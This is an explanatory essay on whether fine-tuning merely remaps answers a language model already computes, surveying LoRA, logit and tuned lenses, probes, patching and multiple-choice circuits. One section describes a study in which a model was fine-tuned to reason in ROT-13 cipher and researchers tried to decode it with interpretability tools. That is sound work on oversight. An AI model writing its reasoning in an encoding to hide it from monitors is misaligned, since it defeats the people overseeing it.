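# Does fine-tuning mainly remap answers a language model already computes?

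## What does it mean to say that fine-tuning only remaps an answer?

Fine-tuning means training an already trained language model further on a smaller, more specific dataset. The learning rate is usually lower than in the original training (pretraining), so each step changes the model less. Companies and researchers use fine-tuning to make a general model follow instructions or do one job well. It is less clear what fine-tuning changes inside the model. It may add knowledge, build a new procedure, or only change how the model expresses things it could already work out. The last possibility is easiest to state for multiple-choice questions.

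Suppose a language model answers "B" to the question "What is the capital of Australia?" with the options A Sydney, B Canberra, C Melbourne and D Perth. It is then fine-tuned on a few hundred multiple-choice questions in which the target output is "river" when A is right, "candle" for B, "violin" for C and "pepper" for D. Afterwards, it answers the Australia question with "candle". The model only had to learn which word replaces each letter, not any geography, provided it still works out its choice as before and a later step converts that choice to the new word. But training could also have produced a new route from the question to "candle" that never passes through the old answer, and the output would be the same.

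Even a table that small can be slow to learn. *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?* (2021) trained language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another and to answer with arbitrary words, such as "cat" for yes and "dog" for no. The models learned far more slowly than when they answered with "yes" and "no". With many of the arbitrary word pairs, median accuracy hardly reached 60% even after 64 examples, where guessing gives about 50%. These models are old and small by current standards, but a task that requires only a simple change may still be hard to learn through training.

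### The parts of a model that matter

Most language models are transformers, which cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers; GPT-3, a large model from 2020, has 96. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process as a running sum. Each token position has one vector, called the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds its result to it. At any depth, the vector is the token's starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added, and each addition stays unless a later layer cancels it. Attention layers move information between token positions, while the other layers work on each position separately.

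To choose the next token, the model multiplies the residual-stream vector at the last position, after the last layer, by a matrix called the unembedding. This gives each token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. In the simplest setting, the model outputs the token with the highest logit, which for the Australia question is "B".

Supervised fine-tuning shows the model prompts and desired outputs, and after each batch it adjusts the weights slightly to make the desired tokens more probable. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which *Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) calls the dominant technique for fine-tuning large models, trains far fewer parameters. It freezes each original weight matrix W and trains only a correction BA, where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. If B has r columns and A has r rows, the correction has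 rank at most r, so it can respond to at most r independent directions in its input. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) gives a figure of 37.7 million trained parameters for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

Such small corrections often suffice. *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments from the AI company Thinking Machines, found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets but fell behind once the data exceeded the capacity of the correction. However, *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods produce weight matrices that differ considerably in structure. Rank counts the directions an edit involves, and a rank-one edit can be in the first layer as easily as in the last, so LoRA's success is not evidence that fine-tuning only changes the surface of a model.

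### The hypothesis, stated formally

Write x for the prompt and split the base model (the model before fine-tuning) into two steps:

output = g(f(x))

Here f(x) is an internal state in which the choice among the options is already settled, and g is the rest of the computation, which turns that choice into a token. Under the remapping hypothesis, the fine-tuned model computes g′(f(x)), with the same f but a new g′. In the example, g turns "option B wins" into the token "B", and g′ turns it into "candle".

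As stated, the hypothesis rules out almost nothing, because we can always let f do nothing and g do everything, and then any fine-tuning changes only g. Requiring f(x) to contain the information needed for the answer doesn't help much, because the prompt contains it too. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, point out that a transformer's internal states, treated as exact real numbers, preserve all the information in the input, which is why earlier work focused on information that is easy to access. So the hypothesis must also require that f(x) hold the answer in a form that a simple function can extract, and that the change from g to g′ be simple.

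In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) say, roughly, that a model possesses a capability over a range of inputs if a linear readout at some layer yields the capability's output, f(x), for every input x in that range. Fine-tuning may then add a further transformation on top, which they call a wrapper if it is confined to a few identifiable components. They describe the definition as idealised, and it has to be loosened for real models. A model that gets 80% of its questions right has no flawless capability to read out, so f(x) has to stand for the option the model chooses, right or wrong.

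The two steps may also overlap. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that a network's computation doesn't divide naturally into layers and that a single representation may span several of them. A model could still be computing whether the answer is Canberra or Sydney in the same layers that already prepare the letter. In that case, whether f has ended by a given layer would be a matter of degree.

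The hypothesis comes from one discussion paragraph in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, a February 2025 paper on fine-tuning services by Davies, Winsor and colleagues. They suggested that fine-tuning amounted to "remapping an already computed answer to a new output format". They did not test the idea, but cited three works. Jain and colleagues studied small purpose-built models, Variengien and Winsor studied how models retrieve information from their context, and Biran and colleagues studied questions that take two steps to answer. Only the work by Jain and colleagues is about fine-tuning.

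### A toy example with four options

How small could the change from g to g′ be? Suppose that late in the base model, at the last token position, the state is h = a_i + u whenever option i wins. The four vectors a_1 to a_4 are fixed directions of length one, at right angles to each other. The remainder u holds everything else (the subject matter, the grammar) and is at right angles to all four. A late weight matrix W reads a_i and writes d_old(i), the direction that gives the letter of option i its high logit. Let d_new(i) be the direction that does the same for the new word. Now add to W the matrix

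M = Σ_i (d_new(i) − d_old(i)) a_iᵀ

Each term is an outer product, a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers. The row part, a_iᵀ, measures how much of a_i the state contains. If option B has won, that measurement is 1 for B and 0 for the other three, so that Mh = d_new(B) − d_old(B), and therefore

(W + M)h = d_old(B) + Wu + d_new(B) − d_old(B) = d_new(B) + Wu

The direction for the letter cancels, the direction for "candle" replaces it, and the rest of the state is unchanged. M is the sum of four outer products, each of rank one, so its rank is at most four. It has the form of a LoRA correction, with the four differences as the columns of B and the four a_iᵀ as the rows of A. In a model whose vectors have 4,096 entries, M has about 16.8 million entries, all determined by eight vectors, or 32,768 numbers.

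Some mappings need a matrix of even lower rank. If the new code rotates the letters, so that A becomes B, B becomes C, C becomes D and D becomes A, the four differences add up to zero and the rank falls to three. Swapping "yes" and "no" in a two-option task takes a matrix of rank one.

Training the toy model would produce nearly the matrix above. This follows from the gradient that *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) derives for a single weight matrix between fixed input and output vectors. The gradient is a sum of outer products, each pairing a token's output direction with an input vector and weighted by the gap between the predicted and the true probability. At the start of fine-tuning, on a question where B wins and B is correct, the model gives "B" a probability near one and "candle" a probability near zero. The first training step therefore adds a small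 multiple of (d_new(B) − d_old(B))hᵀ. The state h also contains the remainder u, but u differs from question to question, so over a varied training set its contributions tend to average out while the a_B part accumulates.

The example uses right angles for convenience. *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (2020) uses the same construction for an image generator and notes that recall is exact when the input directions are orthogonal and of unit length. Otherwise, one can choose the matrix that minimises the error. If the directions overlap slightly, a win for B also adds a little of "river" and "pepper", but this does no harm as long as "candle" keeps the highest logit. The matrix also has ample room for four associations, since *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) proves that a square matrix can store a number of them that grows almost with the square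 of its width.

The toy treats output words as bare directions, but in real models answer words carry meaning. Swapping yes and no is the simplest edit in the toy, yet real models have trouble doing it when the request comes through the prompt. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) reports a test in which the model had to reply "No" when a series of steps led back to the starting point and "Yes" when it did not. Examples in the prompt alone did badly, and fine-tuning did much better. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) attributes failures of this kind to the existing meanings of the answer words, which the theory assumes are neutral symbols. Fine-tuning can weaken the influence of those meanings. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) describes training on 22 datasets with about 30,000 arbitrary symbols as labels. For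 some datasets, this restored an ability to follow flipped labels that earlier instruction training had removed.

The most important assumption is that the a_i exist, meaning that the same direction marks a win for option B in a question about Australia and in a question about organic chemistry. If each subject had its own direction for "B wins", M would need four terms per subject, and training on geography would have no effect on chemistry questions. We can't tell from the algebra whether subjects share these directions, so we have to look inside models.

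### No new knowledge, no new computation, late layers only

People who call fine-tuning shallow may mean that the model gains no new knowledge, that it gains no new computation, or that only its last layers change. The remapping hypothesis is a version of the second claim, limited to how the model computes the answer.

Researchers often conflate these. The best-known general statement, the superficial alignment hypothesis, holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining and that later training teaches it which format to use. Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that the hypothesis leaves "knowledge" and "capabilities" undefined, so people have supported it with quite different findings, namely that a thousand examples are enough, that a few parameters are enough, and that a good prompt is enough. A survey paragraph in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised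 Fine-Tuning* (2026) likewise presents work on eliciting existing capabilities, work on where facts are stored, and a finding that the final layers drive instruction-following as though each supported the others.

Fine-tuning can teach a model no new facts and still require a new computation and changes far from the output. Suppose the fine-tuning data present two multiple-choice questions at a time, and the model must print "candle" if the correct options have the same letter and "pepper" if they do not. The base model can already answer every question, so it needs no new facts. But comparing the answers is a new computation if nothing in pretraining required it. It may well also require changes far from the output, because the model has to compute the first answer early enough for later layers to retrieve and compare it, while the base model may not compute that answer until the last layers.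 Conversely, fine-tuning can add new facts while changing only the layers near the output, as when someone freezes all but the last few layers and trains the model on the history of an invented country.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, measured this kind of split in six open base models and their further-trained versions, which had to judge whether a German text came from a human or an AI. Simple classifiers (linear probes) trained on the internal vectors of one version worked almost as well on the other at the positions of the text, so the models' representation of the text had changed little. But their answers had changed, on average for the worse. Laubrock then built hybrids from the lower layers of one version and the upper layers of the other. On summaries of textbook chapters, the base version of Apertus scored +0.43 on a sensitivity scale where zero is chance, and the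 fine-tuned version scored −0.04. Putting eight fine-tuned layers under 24 base layers was enough to remove the base model's ability, giving a score of −0.50. That is worse than either original version, so combining the layers evidently added some disturbance, and Laubrock cautions that the result does not show the difference is computed in those early layers. Still, the weights that carried the change were near the bottom of the network, which is hard to reconcile with the view that only the final layers matter.

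How deeply fine-tuning changes a model may depend on the training objective. *The learner who does not learn* (2026), a study of language models as tutors, found that 75–93% of the update (measured by its energy) went into the readout when an edit that ignored the context could satisfy the training targets. The depth of the change varied with what the objective required. If that holds more widely, whether fine-tuning remaps answers depends on the task, and a dataset that assigns a fixed word to each option is about as favourable a case for remapping as one could design.

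### Five predictions

For that favourable case the formal statement has consequences that one can check.

If fine-tuning only remaps answers, accuracy in the new format cannot exceed the accuracy of f. Since g′ receives only the option that f selects, it cannot correct a wrong choice, and a model that picks the right option on 800 of 1,000 questions should print the right word on at most 800. However, the accuracy of f may be higher than the base model's printed score. A base model that rambles when it should give a letter has a poor printed score but perhaps a good f, so a gain over the printed score does not refute remapping. If f(x) also includes a degree of support for each option, accuracy could exceed the limit by a few points without any change to f, because g′ could correct, for example, a standing preference for option A.

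A much sharper prediction is that errors match question by question. If the base model wrongly picks Sydney, the fine-tuned model should print "river". Two models that each miss 200 of 1,000 questions would share about 40 misses if their errors were unrelated. Under pure remapping, they would share all 200 and choose the same wrong option each time. Real models always share more than 40 because hard questions are hard for most of them, so the overlap should be compared with the base model's overlap with a different model of similar accuracy. Training complicates the prediction because the target words encode the correct answers rather than the base model's answers, so every training question the base model gets wrong trains the fine-tuned model away from pure remapping. This matters little at first because the other 80% of the examples fit the remapping, but with long training on a small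 dataset the model could memorize the exceptions.

The mapping should also transfer to subjects absent from the fine-tuning data, because nothing in M refers to geography. A model fine-tuned only on geography questions should answer law questions in the new code about as well as it answered them with letters. If it has instead learned to link Australian cities directly to "candle", it will do worse on the law questions in the new code than it did with letters.

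If fine-tuning only remaps an answer, training only the layers after the model has computed f should be enough. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every weight that influences the output, so changes in the early layers do not show that the task required them. Success with the early layers frozen does not prove remapping either, because a few trainable layers can also learn new things. Failure is more informative, though a sceptic can always reply that f was not yet complete at the layer where training began.

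Finally, the old answer should stay readable inside the fine-tuned model before the new one appears. What stays readable depends on where the edit is. Suppose a late layer still writes the direction for "B" and a layer after it replaces that with the direction for "candle". Then the logit lens, a method that applies the unembedding to intermediate layers, should show "B" before "candle". In the toy example it would show no letter, because M changes the matrix that used to write it. The model still computes a_B, which marks that option B has won, but finding it takes a probe trained on the base model.

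## What can the logit lens, probes and patching show about an answer inside a model?

Researchers have to look in the residual stream to find out whether a model that prints "candle" first chose option B, because the output alone doesn't show this. They can decode the stream's vectors with a lens or a probe, or they can alter a vector mid-run and see whether the output changes. Showing that fine-tuning remapped an answer takes both kinds of evidence, because the old answer must be present and the model must use it.

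### The logit lens

The logit lens comes from a 2020 blog post, *interpreting GPT*, by the pseudonymous nostalgebraist. A model normally applies its unembedding once, after the last layer. But the vectors after every layer have the same length, so one can apply the unembedding to any of them. Take the residual-stream vector h_l after layer l. Normalise it as the model normalises its last vector (the operation LN subtracts the mean, divides by the standard deviation and usually applies a learned rescaling). Multiply by the unembedding matrix W_U to get a logit for every token. Then turn the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

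softmax(W_U LN(h_l))

A toy model has three layers, vectors of four numbers and a vocabulary of three tokens: "A", "B" and "the". Its unembedding doubles the first number to score "A", the second to score "B" and the third to score "the", and it ignores the fourth. The model has no learned rescaling.

| After layer | h | LN(h) | Logits for "A", "B", "the" | Probability of "B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
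| 1 | (0, 0, 1, −1) | (0, 0, 1.41, −1.41) | 0, 0, 2.83 | 5% |
| 2 | (0, 1, 1, −2) | (0, 0.82, 0.82, −1.63) | 0, 1.63, 1.63 | 46% |
| 3 | (0, 3, 0, −3) | (0, 1.41, 0, −1.41) | 0, 2.83, 0 | 89% |

After layer 1 the lens ranks "the" highest, after layer 2 "B" is tied with it, and after layer 3 the reading is the model's output. GPT-2 behaves roughly like this over its 48 layers. The earliest readings often look like nonsense, later ones are words of the right kind, and the final prediction often forms well before the last layer.

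The logit lens shows what a model would output if it skipped all the layers after the one being read. Ordinary training doesn't prepare a model to skip layers, so the reading can be misleading.

### Why a failed reading is weak evidence

As nostalgebraist pointed out, a model could perform exactly GPT-2's computation and still make the lens fail, for example by rotating its vectors from layer to layer. In the toy model, a simpler change is enough. If we swap the second and fourth numbers of its state after layer 2, which gives (0, −2, 1, 1), and change layer 3 to use them in that order, the output stays the same, but the lens now gives "B" a probability of less than 1% instead of 46%.

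Real models do drift in this way. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) averaged the lens's probability for each token over many texts and compared this average with the final layer's. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two differed by about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. A gap of 4 bits would arise if the lens gave the tokens the model uses a sixteenth of their final-layer probability and put the rest on tokens it hardly ever uses. By comparison, the final outputs of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differ by 0.0068 bits on this measure.

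This bias can also produce false successes. If the lens tends to output "A" at layer 15 whatever the question, then seeing "A" there on a question about Australia is not evidence that the model has computed the answer. To be evidence, the lens's output has to change with the answer from one question to the next.

Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the logit lens's top token is often the input token at that position. With a prompt ending in "Answer:", the lens might show little but a colon until late in the network, whether or not the model had already picked Canberra.

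A method that works on one model may also fail on another. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested DoLa, a method meant to make answers more truthful by contrasting the final layer's probabilities with lens readings from an earlier layer. On single-answer questions from the TruthfulQA benchmark, DoLa raised accuracy from 26% to 32% for the first Llama 7B and from 23% to 26% for Pythia 6.9B. It did not change accuracy for five other models and lowered it for three. DoLa also relies on the assumption that facts emerge gradually across layers, so these results are not purely a failure of the lens. Still, they are a good reason not to assume that a finding about "the layer where the answer appears" in one model holds for another.

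Even a lens with perfect coordinates would miss some answers. It shows single tokens, so a word that takes two tokens appears at best as its first piece. The answer may also be at another position. In one of nostalgebraist's examples, GPT-2 had to repeat the word "plasma" from earlier in the text. The lens showed the word at the last position only in the very last layers, although the model had preserved it at the place where it first occurred. The direction a_B, which marks "option B has won" and is the state that matters most for remapping, may not correspond to any word.

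### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues built the tuned lens to correct for the drift. For each layer they learn a matrix A_l and a vector b_l, which together translate that layer's vector into the coordinates of the last layer (a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift is an affine map). The rest is as before:

softmax(W_U LN(A_l h_l + b_l))

Training adjusts only A_l and b_l, keeping the model frozen, so that the lens's probabilities match the model's final output probabilities. This target suits a test for f(x) because it is the model's own output, whether right or wrong.

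The tuned lens has much less bias than the logit lens, and there is some evidence that it relies on the same information as the model. In Pythia 410M, Belrose and colleagues looked for the directions whose removal most changed the lens's prediction at layer 18. They then removed each direction from the model's state, by setting the state's value along that direction to its average, and measured how much the model's output changed. The rank correlation between the two effects was 0.89, and they found no direction that affected the lens's prediction but not the model's output.

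However, the tuned lens is trained to predict the model's final output, so it may predict an answer before the model has computed it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) observed that tuned-lens readings can show the answer in early layers and miss the intermediate concepts. The choice of lens also changes what the early layers seem to contain. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that the top-ranked tokens in those layers were mostly very common ones with the tuned lens and mostly uncommon ones with the logit lens.

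The same weakness could spoil a test of remapping. Suppose someone trained a tuned lens on the quiz outputs of the fine-tuned model and found "candle" in the middle layers. The matrix A_l might have learned to map the direction for "B has won" to the direction for "candle", so that the lens did the remapping instead of the model. A lens trained on the base model avoids this.

### Linear probes

A linear probe, unlike the logit lens, doesn't use the model's vocabulary. Researchers collect the vectors at one layer and position for, say, 1,000 questions and label each vector with the option the model went on to choose. They then train a classifier that scores each label by a weighted sum of the vector's entries. This yields the classifier's accuracy and a direction for each label. A probe can detect that the model has settled on option B even if no word expresses this, so it fits the definition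 of f(x) better than a lens does.

A linear probe trained on 1,000 questions, with 4,096 numbers per vector, can generally fit any labels, even random ones, so only its accuracy on new questions is informative. Even that accuracy can mislead, because the probe may memorise which words go with which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the usual safeguard, a control task that gives each word a random label. If the probe does about as well on the random labels as on the real ones, its accuracy is weak evidence about the model.

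A failed linear probe shows only that the information is not available in linear form, not that it is absent, a distinction that *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) emphasises. A more flexible probe might find the information, but the more flexible the probe, the more of the answer it may be computing itself. In the extreme case, the probe is another language model that recovers the question from the vector and answers it itself.

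What a probe finds depends on the labels used to train it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a probe on last-layer vectors from trials in which the model had given the wrong value. The probe recovered the right value 73.9% of the time, 37 times the chance rate. So a probe trained on correct answers can find an answer that the model is not about to give, and it would be a mistake to treat that answer as f(x).

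A model doesn't necessarily use the information a probe detects. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a probe for the truth of statements at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each vector from a few of many learned directions (features), to remove small groups of features, and counted how often the model's true/false answer flipped. Removing features that ranked high both in the probe and in their estimated influence on the model's answer flipped up to 27% of answers. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only in the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. When they repeated the test with five random seeds, the gap shrank to 10.5% against 5.9%, with random features still at 1%. The features a probe weighs most therefore do affect the model's answers, but they are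 a poor guide to what it mainly relies on.

### Activation patching

Activation patching directly tests whether a model uses the information in its internal state. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) focuses on a version that overwrites part of that state with the state from a run on a different prompt. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter stores the vectors from the first run, then runs the second prompt again with the vector at one layer and one position replaced by its stored counterpart. If the model now answers "Paris", that vector was enough to carry the difference between the two prompts. If it still answers "Rome", either the difference was elsewhere or another copy of it made up for the change.

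In the quiz example, one could ask for the capital of Victoria instead of Australia and keep the same four options, which changes the answer from B to C. Copying the last position's vector from the Victoria run into the Australia run should then turn "B" into "C" from some layer onwards. But a patch transfers everything in the vector. After the last layer, it always transfers the output, because the output depends only on that vector. Somewhat earlier, it may transfer the already selected letter "C" rather than the choice of Melbourne. Distinguishing the two requires an edit that changes only one piece of information in the vector.

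### Where reading and control come apart

Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, made such edits in Gemma-3-4B-it, which has 34 layers. They gave it prompts like "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it can answer by working out Texas and then Austin. Besides the logit lens, they used the Jacobian lens introduced by Gurnee and colleagues, which multiplies h_l by a matrix J_l before the unembedding. J_l is the effect of a small change at layer l on the final vectors at the same and later positions, averaged over many texts. The Jacobian lens therefore shows words that a vector tends to make the model produce later, as well as the next token.

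With this lens, "Texas" was among the top five words at the Dallas token from layer 6, and at the last token of the prompt from layer 23. These readings don't show whether the model uses the state at either position. Zahedi and colleagues then removed the part of the vector that pointed towards "Texas" and added a stronger component towards "California". At the Dallas token, this changed the answer to Sacramento. Across 40 pairs of American cities, editing the best layer produced the new state's capital 92% of the time, and a similar test with countries reached 98%. At the last token, the same edit succeeded in at most 8% of the American pairs and 22% of the country pairs. On the Dallas question, the last-token edit made the model print "California".

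Copying the last token's whole vector from a prompt about Oakland changed the answer from layer 25 onwards, so that vector did control the output. The state's name was readable in the vector, but the model did not work out the capital from that copy of the name. The evidence covers one small model and a few dozen questions. The edit to the state's name also changes only one direction in the vector, so the last token could hold the state in some other form that the edit left intact.

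The Jacobian lens can also miss information that the model uses. In tasks where the model had to give an antonym or a French translation, swapping the input word along its lens direction worked at most 7% of the time. Copying the word's entire vector from another prompt changed the answer in 80–88% of cases, so the model was using information in that vector. Yet at layer 4 the lens ranked the word only about 200th at its own position. Zahedi and colleagues suspect that averaging over many texts blurs words with many meanings.

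A comparison of edit directions may matter most for remapping. Adding a word's logit-lens direction to the last token made the model print that word in at least 90% of cases from layers 6–8 onwards. The same kind of direction was nearly useless for changing what the model reasoned from. On questions about capitals, replacing one country with another at layer 20 worked for 2% of pairs with logit-lens directions and 73% with Jacobian-lens directions. So if adding the direction for "C" makes the model print "C", the result is evidence about g, the step to output, but perhaps not about how the model chose its answer.

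### A model that reasons in cipher

Fang and Marks (December 2025) came closest to directly testing a changed output format. In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, they fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model to write its reasoning in ROT-13, a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so "Albany" becomes "Nyonal". They wanted to know whether people could still follow the model's encoded reasoning, but their results also show roughly how far into the network the English lasts.

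DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B writes out its reasoning before it answers. Fang and Marks collected its responses to user prompts from a public chat dataset, converted the reasoning to ROT-13 and left the answers in English. They then trained the model on 85,500 of these examples for two epochs, using rank-8 LoRA on the attention and feed-forward weights and leaving the unembedding unchanged. Prompting alone did not produce legible ROT-13 reasoning in any of the open models they tried, which were Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen3 models.

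The fine-tuned model correctly answered 72% of 50 questions that each require identifying a person and then a state. One question asks for the capital of the home state of the first American woman in space, so the model has to identify Sally Ride, then California, then Sacramento. The model's reasoning, converted back to English, named the right person in 73.5% of cases and the right state in 83.7%, allowing for small misspellings.

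Fang and Marks checked how often the logit lens's top token was the English translation of the word the model wrote in cipher. Accuracy was low at layer 40 and peaked around layer 58, out of 80. In transcripts of the lens's top tokens, "Roosevelt" and "capital" appear among word fragments at layer 40, while at layer 60 a reader can follow the argument from the president to New York to Albany. A small language model rewrote these transcripts as readable paragraphs, and a larger one graded them against the true reasoning. The paragraphs from layer 58 scored much higher than those from layer 40. Averaging the logits of layers 54 to 62 hardly helped, but dropping the tokens with low logits at layer 58 helped considerably.

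The content could still have been present at layer 40, even though the lens read it poorly there. Fang and Marks also built a reference vector for each person and state from the plain English name, and compared it with the model's vectors while the model reasoned in cipher. The vectors matched best where the encoded text mentioned that person or state. This effect peaked around layer 20 and then faded slowly. The comparison detects what a passage is about rather than which word comes next, so it isn't interchangeable with the lens. Still, the model's vectors resembled the plain English concept many layers before the lens could show English words.

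This is much what remapping would look like, with an English word forming first and the last twenty or so layers turning it into cipher. The new g′ also has to do more than look up one of four code words, because cipher words tend to split into several tokens, which the model has to produce in order.

But Fang and Marks only read the vectors. They did not test whether replacing "Albany" with "Boston" at layer 58 would produce the cipher for Boston, so the English word could have no effect on the answer, like "Texas" at the last token of the Dallas question. Their training targets were also translations of the model's own English reasoning. Fang and Marks acknowledge that this, together with the low rank, may have steered training towards a solution that preserves the base model's internal states. They also worked as though the base model were no longer available. Their readings show English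 inside the fine-tuned model, but they do not show that the computation producing it is the same as before.

The ROT-13 result doesn't extend straightforwardly to multiple-choice questions. A cipher word always stands for the same English word, but an option's letter depends on its place in the list, so Canberra is "B" only because it is listed second. Before it prints "candle", a model fine-tuned on the quiz might form "Canberra", "B", or only a direction that marks the second option as the answer. The ROT-13 result doesn't favour any of these, and a lens might not detect the last one.

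### An ordering of evidence

For the quiz in which "candle" stands for B, these findings would support remapping, from the weakest to the strongest:

1. The lens shows the old answer. "B" rises before "candle" does, and on other questions the letter changes with the model's choice. A failure here counts for little.
2. A probe finds the choice. Trained on some subjects, it predicts the model's choices in others, and it fails when the labels are random. The choice is then available in a simple form, whether or not a word expresses it. The probe has been free to learn, however, so its success needs more controls than the lens's.
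3. The model uses the choice. Replacing the direction for "B has won" with the one for "C has won" turns "candle" into "violin", while a random edit of the same size does nothing.
4. Fine-tuning has left the choice unchanged. The probe and the edit come from the base model and work in the fine-tuned one without retraining, and the two models choose the same option on each question, mistakes included.

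A finding lower on the list does not require those above it. The antonym experiments in *MicroLens* showed that the model used information the lens did not detect. The ROT-13 study provides the first kind of evidence and part of the second. Belrose and colleagues found a hint of the fourth on ordinary text, where a tuned lens trained on a base model still worked well on a fine-tuned version.

Even with the fourth finding, a fine-tuned model that responds to edits of the old choice might also have learned a direct route from the question to "candle" that gives the same answers. To rule that out, researchers would have to erase the old choice from the model and check that its accuracy in the new code falls to 25%, the level of guessing.

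## How does a language model answer a multiple-choice question?

To answer "B" to the question about Australia's capital, a model has to work out that the capital is Canberra and find the letter next to Canberra in the list of options. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022) call the ability to link options to their labels "multiple choice symbol binding". If a model first chooses an answer and then finds its letter, using separate parts of the network, fine-tuning could change how it picks the letter without changing which answer it chooses.

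### Knowing the answer without finding its letter

Some models have some of the knowledge a question tests but can't match the answer to its letter. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested DeepMind's Chinchilla models on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions from many subjects. The 7-billion-parameter model gave the right letter 26% of the time, which is about chance, but was right 32% of the time when scored by the probabilities it gave to the text of each option. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 68% by letter and 65% by text. The smaller model also failed on artificial questions that only asked which option repeated a given word. It spread its probability evenly over A, B, C and D, so it gave answers in the right format but couldn't pick the correct letter. In *Listening to the Wise Few*, Tulchinskii, Kushnareva and colleagues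 (2024) also warn that scoring a model by its letters can understate its knowledge.

*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) introduces the Colors task, which tests whether a model can choose the letter of the right answer and requires almost no knowledge. A typical prompt reads "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?" and lists yellow, grey, blue and pink as options A to D. The tested models always named the right colour when allowed to answer in words, so any error in the multiple-choice version comes from the format.

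They also ran the Colors task on saved checkpoints of Olmo 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Accuracy rose from near chance after 80,000 steps of pretraining to near 100% after 100,000, but some checkpoints that did well on Colors still did poorly on harder datasets. The model evidently learned to label options fairly quickly, and separately from much of the knowledge it needs for real questions. The gap between the logit of the right letter and those of the others kept growing long afterward.

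### The letter heads of Chinchilla

The labelling depends mostly on attention. Each attention layer contains several heads, which work in parallel. At the current position, a head computes a vector called a query. It also computes a vector called a key for the current position and each earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more the head copies from that key's position.

Lieberum and colleagues looked for the heads that produce the letter in Chinchilla 70B, which has 80 layers with 64 heads each. They measured how much each component directly raised the logit of the right letter and found that 45 components (32 heads and 13 feed-forward layers) accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. When they patched all 45 from a run on one question into a run on another, the model mostly gave the first question's letter.

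Some of these heads, the "correct letter heads", attend from the last position of the prompt to the right letter in the list and copy it to the output. Other heads, which Lieberum and colleagues call content gatherers, attend to the text of the right option and bring information about it to the last position, where it shapes the correct letter heads' query. On the Australia question, that query would amount to "the second label", and the key at "B" would match it.

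Lieberum and colleagues tested whether the query encodes a label's position in the list ("second") or its letter ("B") by replacing A to D with random capital letters. With the usual letters, they could compress the heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without any loss. With random letters, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the effect. So the signal depends partly on the label's position and partly on the familiar letters. With the digits 1 to 4 as labels, Chinchilla did the task badly and these heads hardly contributed.

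This early study covered one closed model and six subjects it was good at. Later studies of open models have found a similar last step, but more complicated computation leading up to it.

### Judging each option

A model reads the list from top to bottom, so it can start computing whether Sydney is the answer before it reaches Canberra. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) looked for this computation in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has 28 layers, and Qwen3-8B, which has 36. The researchers trained a linear probe on the models' activations at the line break after each option to predict whether that option was the answer. They used 2,365 school science questions from the ARC-Easy dataset and kept 10% of them for testing.

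The probe was weak in early layers, improved through the middle of the network and stayed good to the end. It was then tested, without retraining, on a version of the Colors task that says "this object" instead of naming one. It ranked the right option first every time from layer 12 onwards in Llama and from layer 20 in Qwen. The same direction therefore marks a good option in both a science question and a question about colours. The colour test is easy, though, because the right option repeats a word from the question.

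Models also use marks like this. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question about the year World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options. They found "correct answer" features that were active on the tokens of 1945, and a fairly small set of attention heads attended to those features. Suppressing the features on 1945 and adding them to another option changed the model's choice. This result comes from a single prompt, but Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, found something similar in four open model families (Llama 3, Qwen 3, Olmo 2 and Gemma 3).

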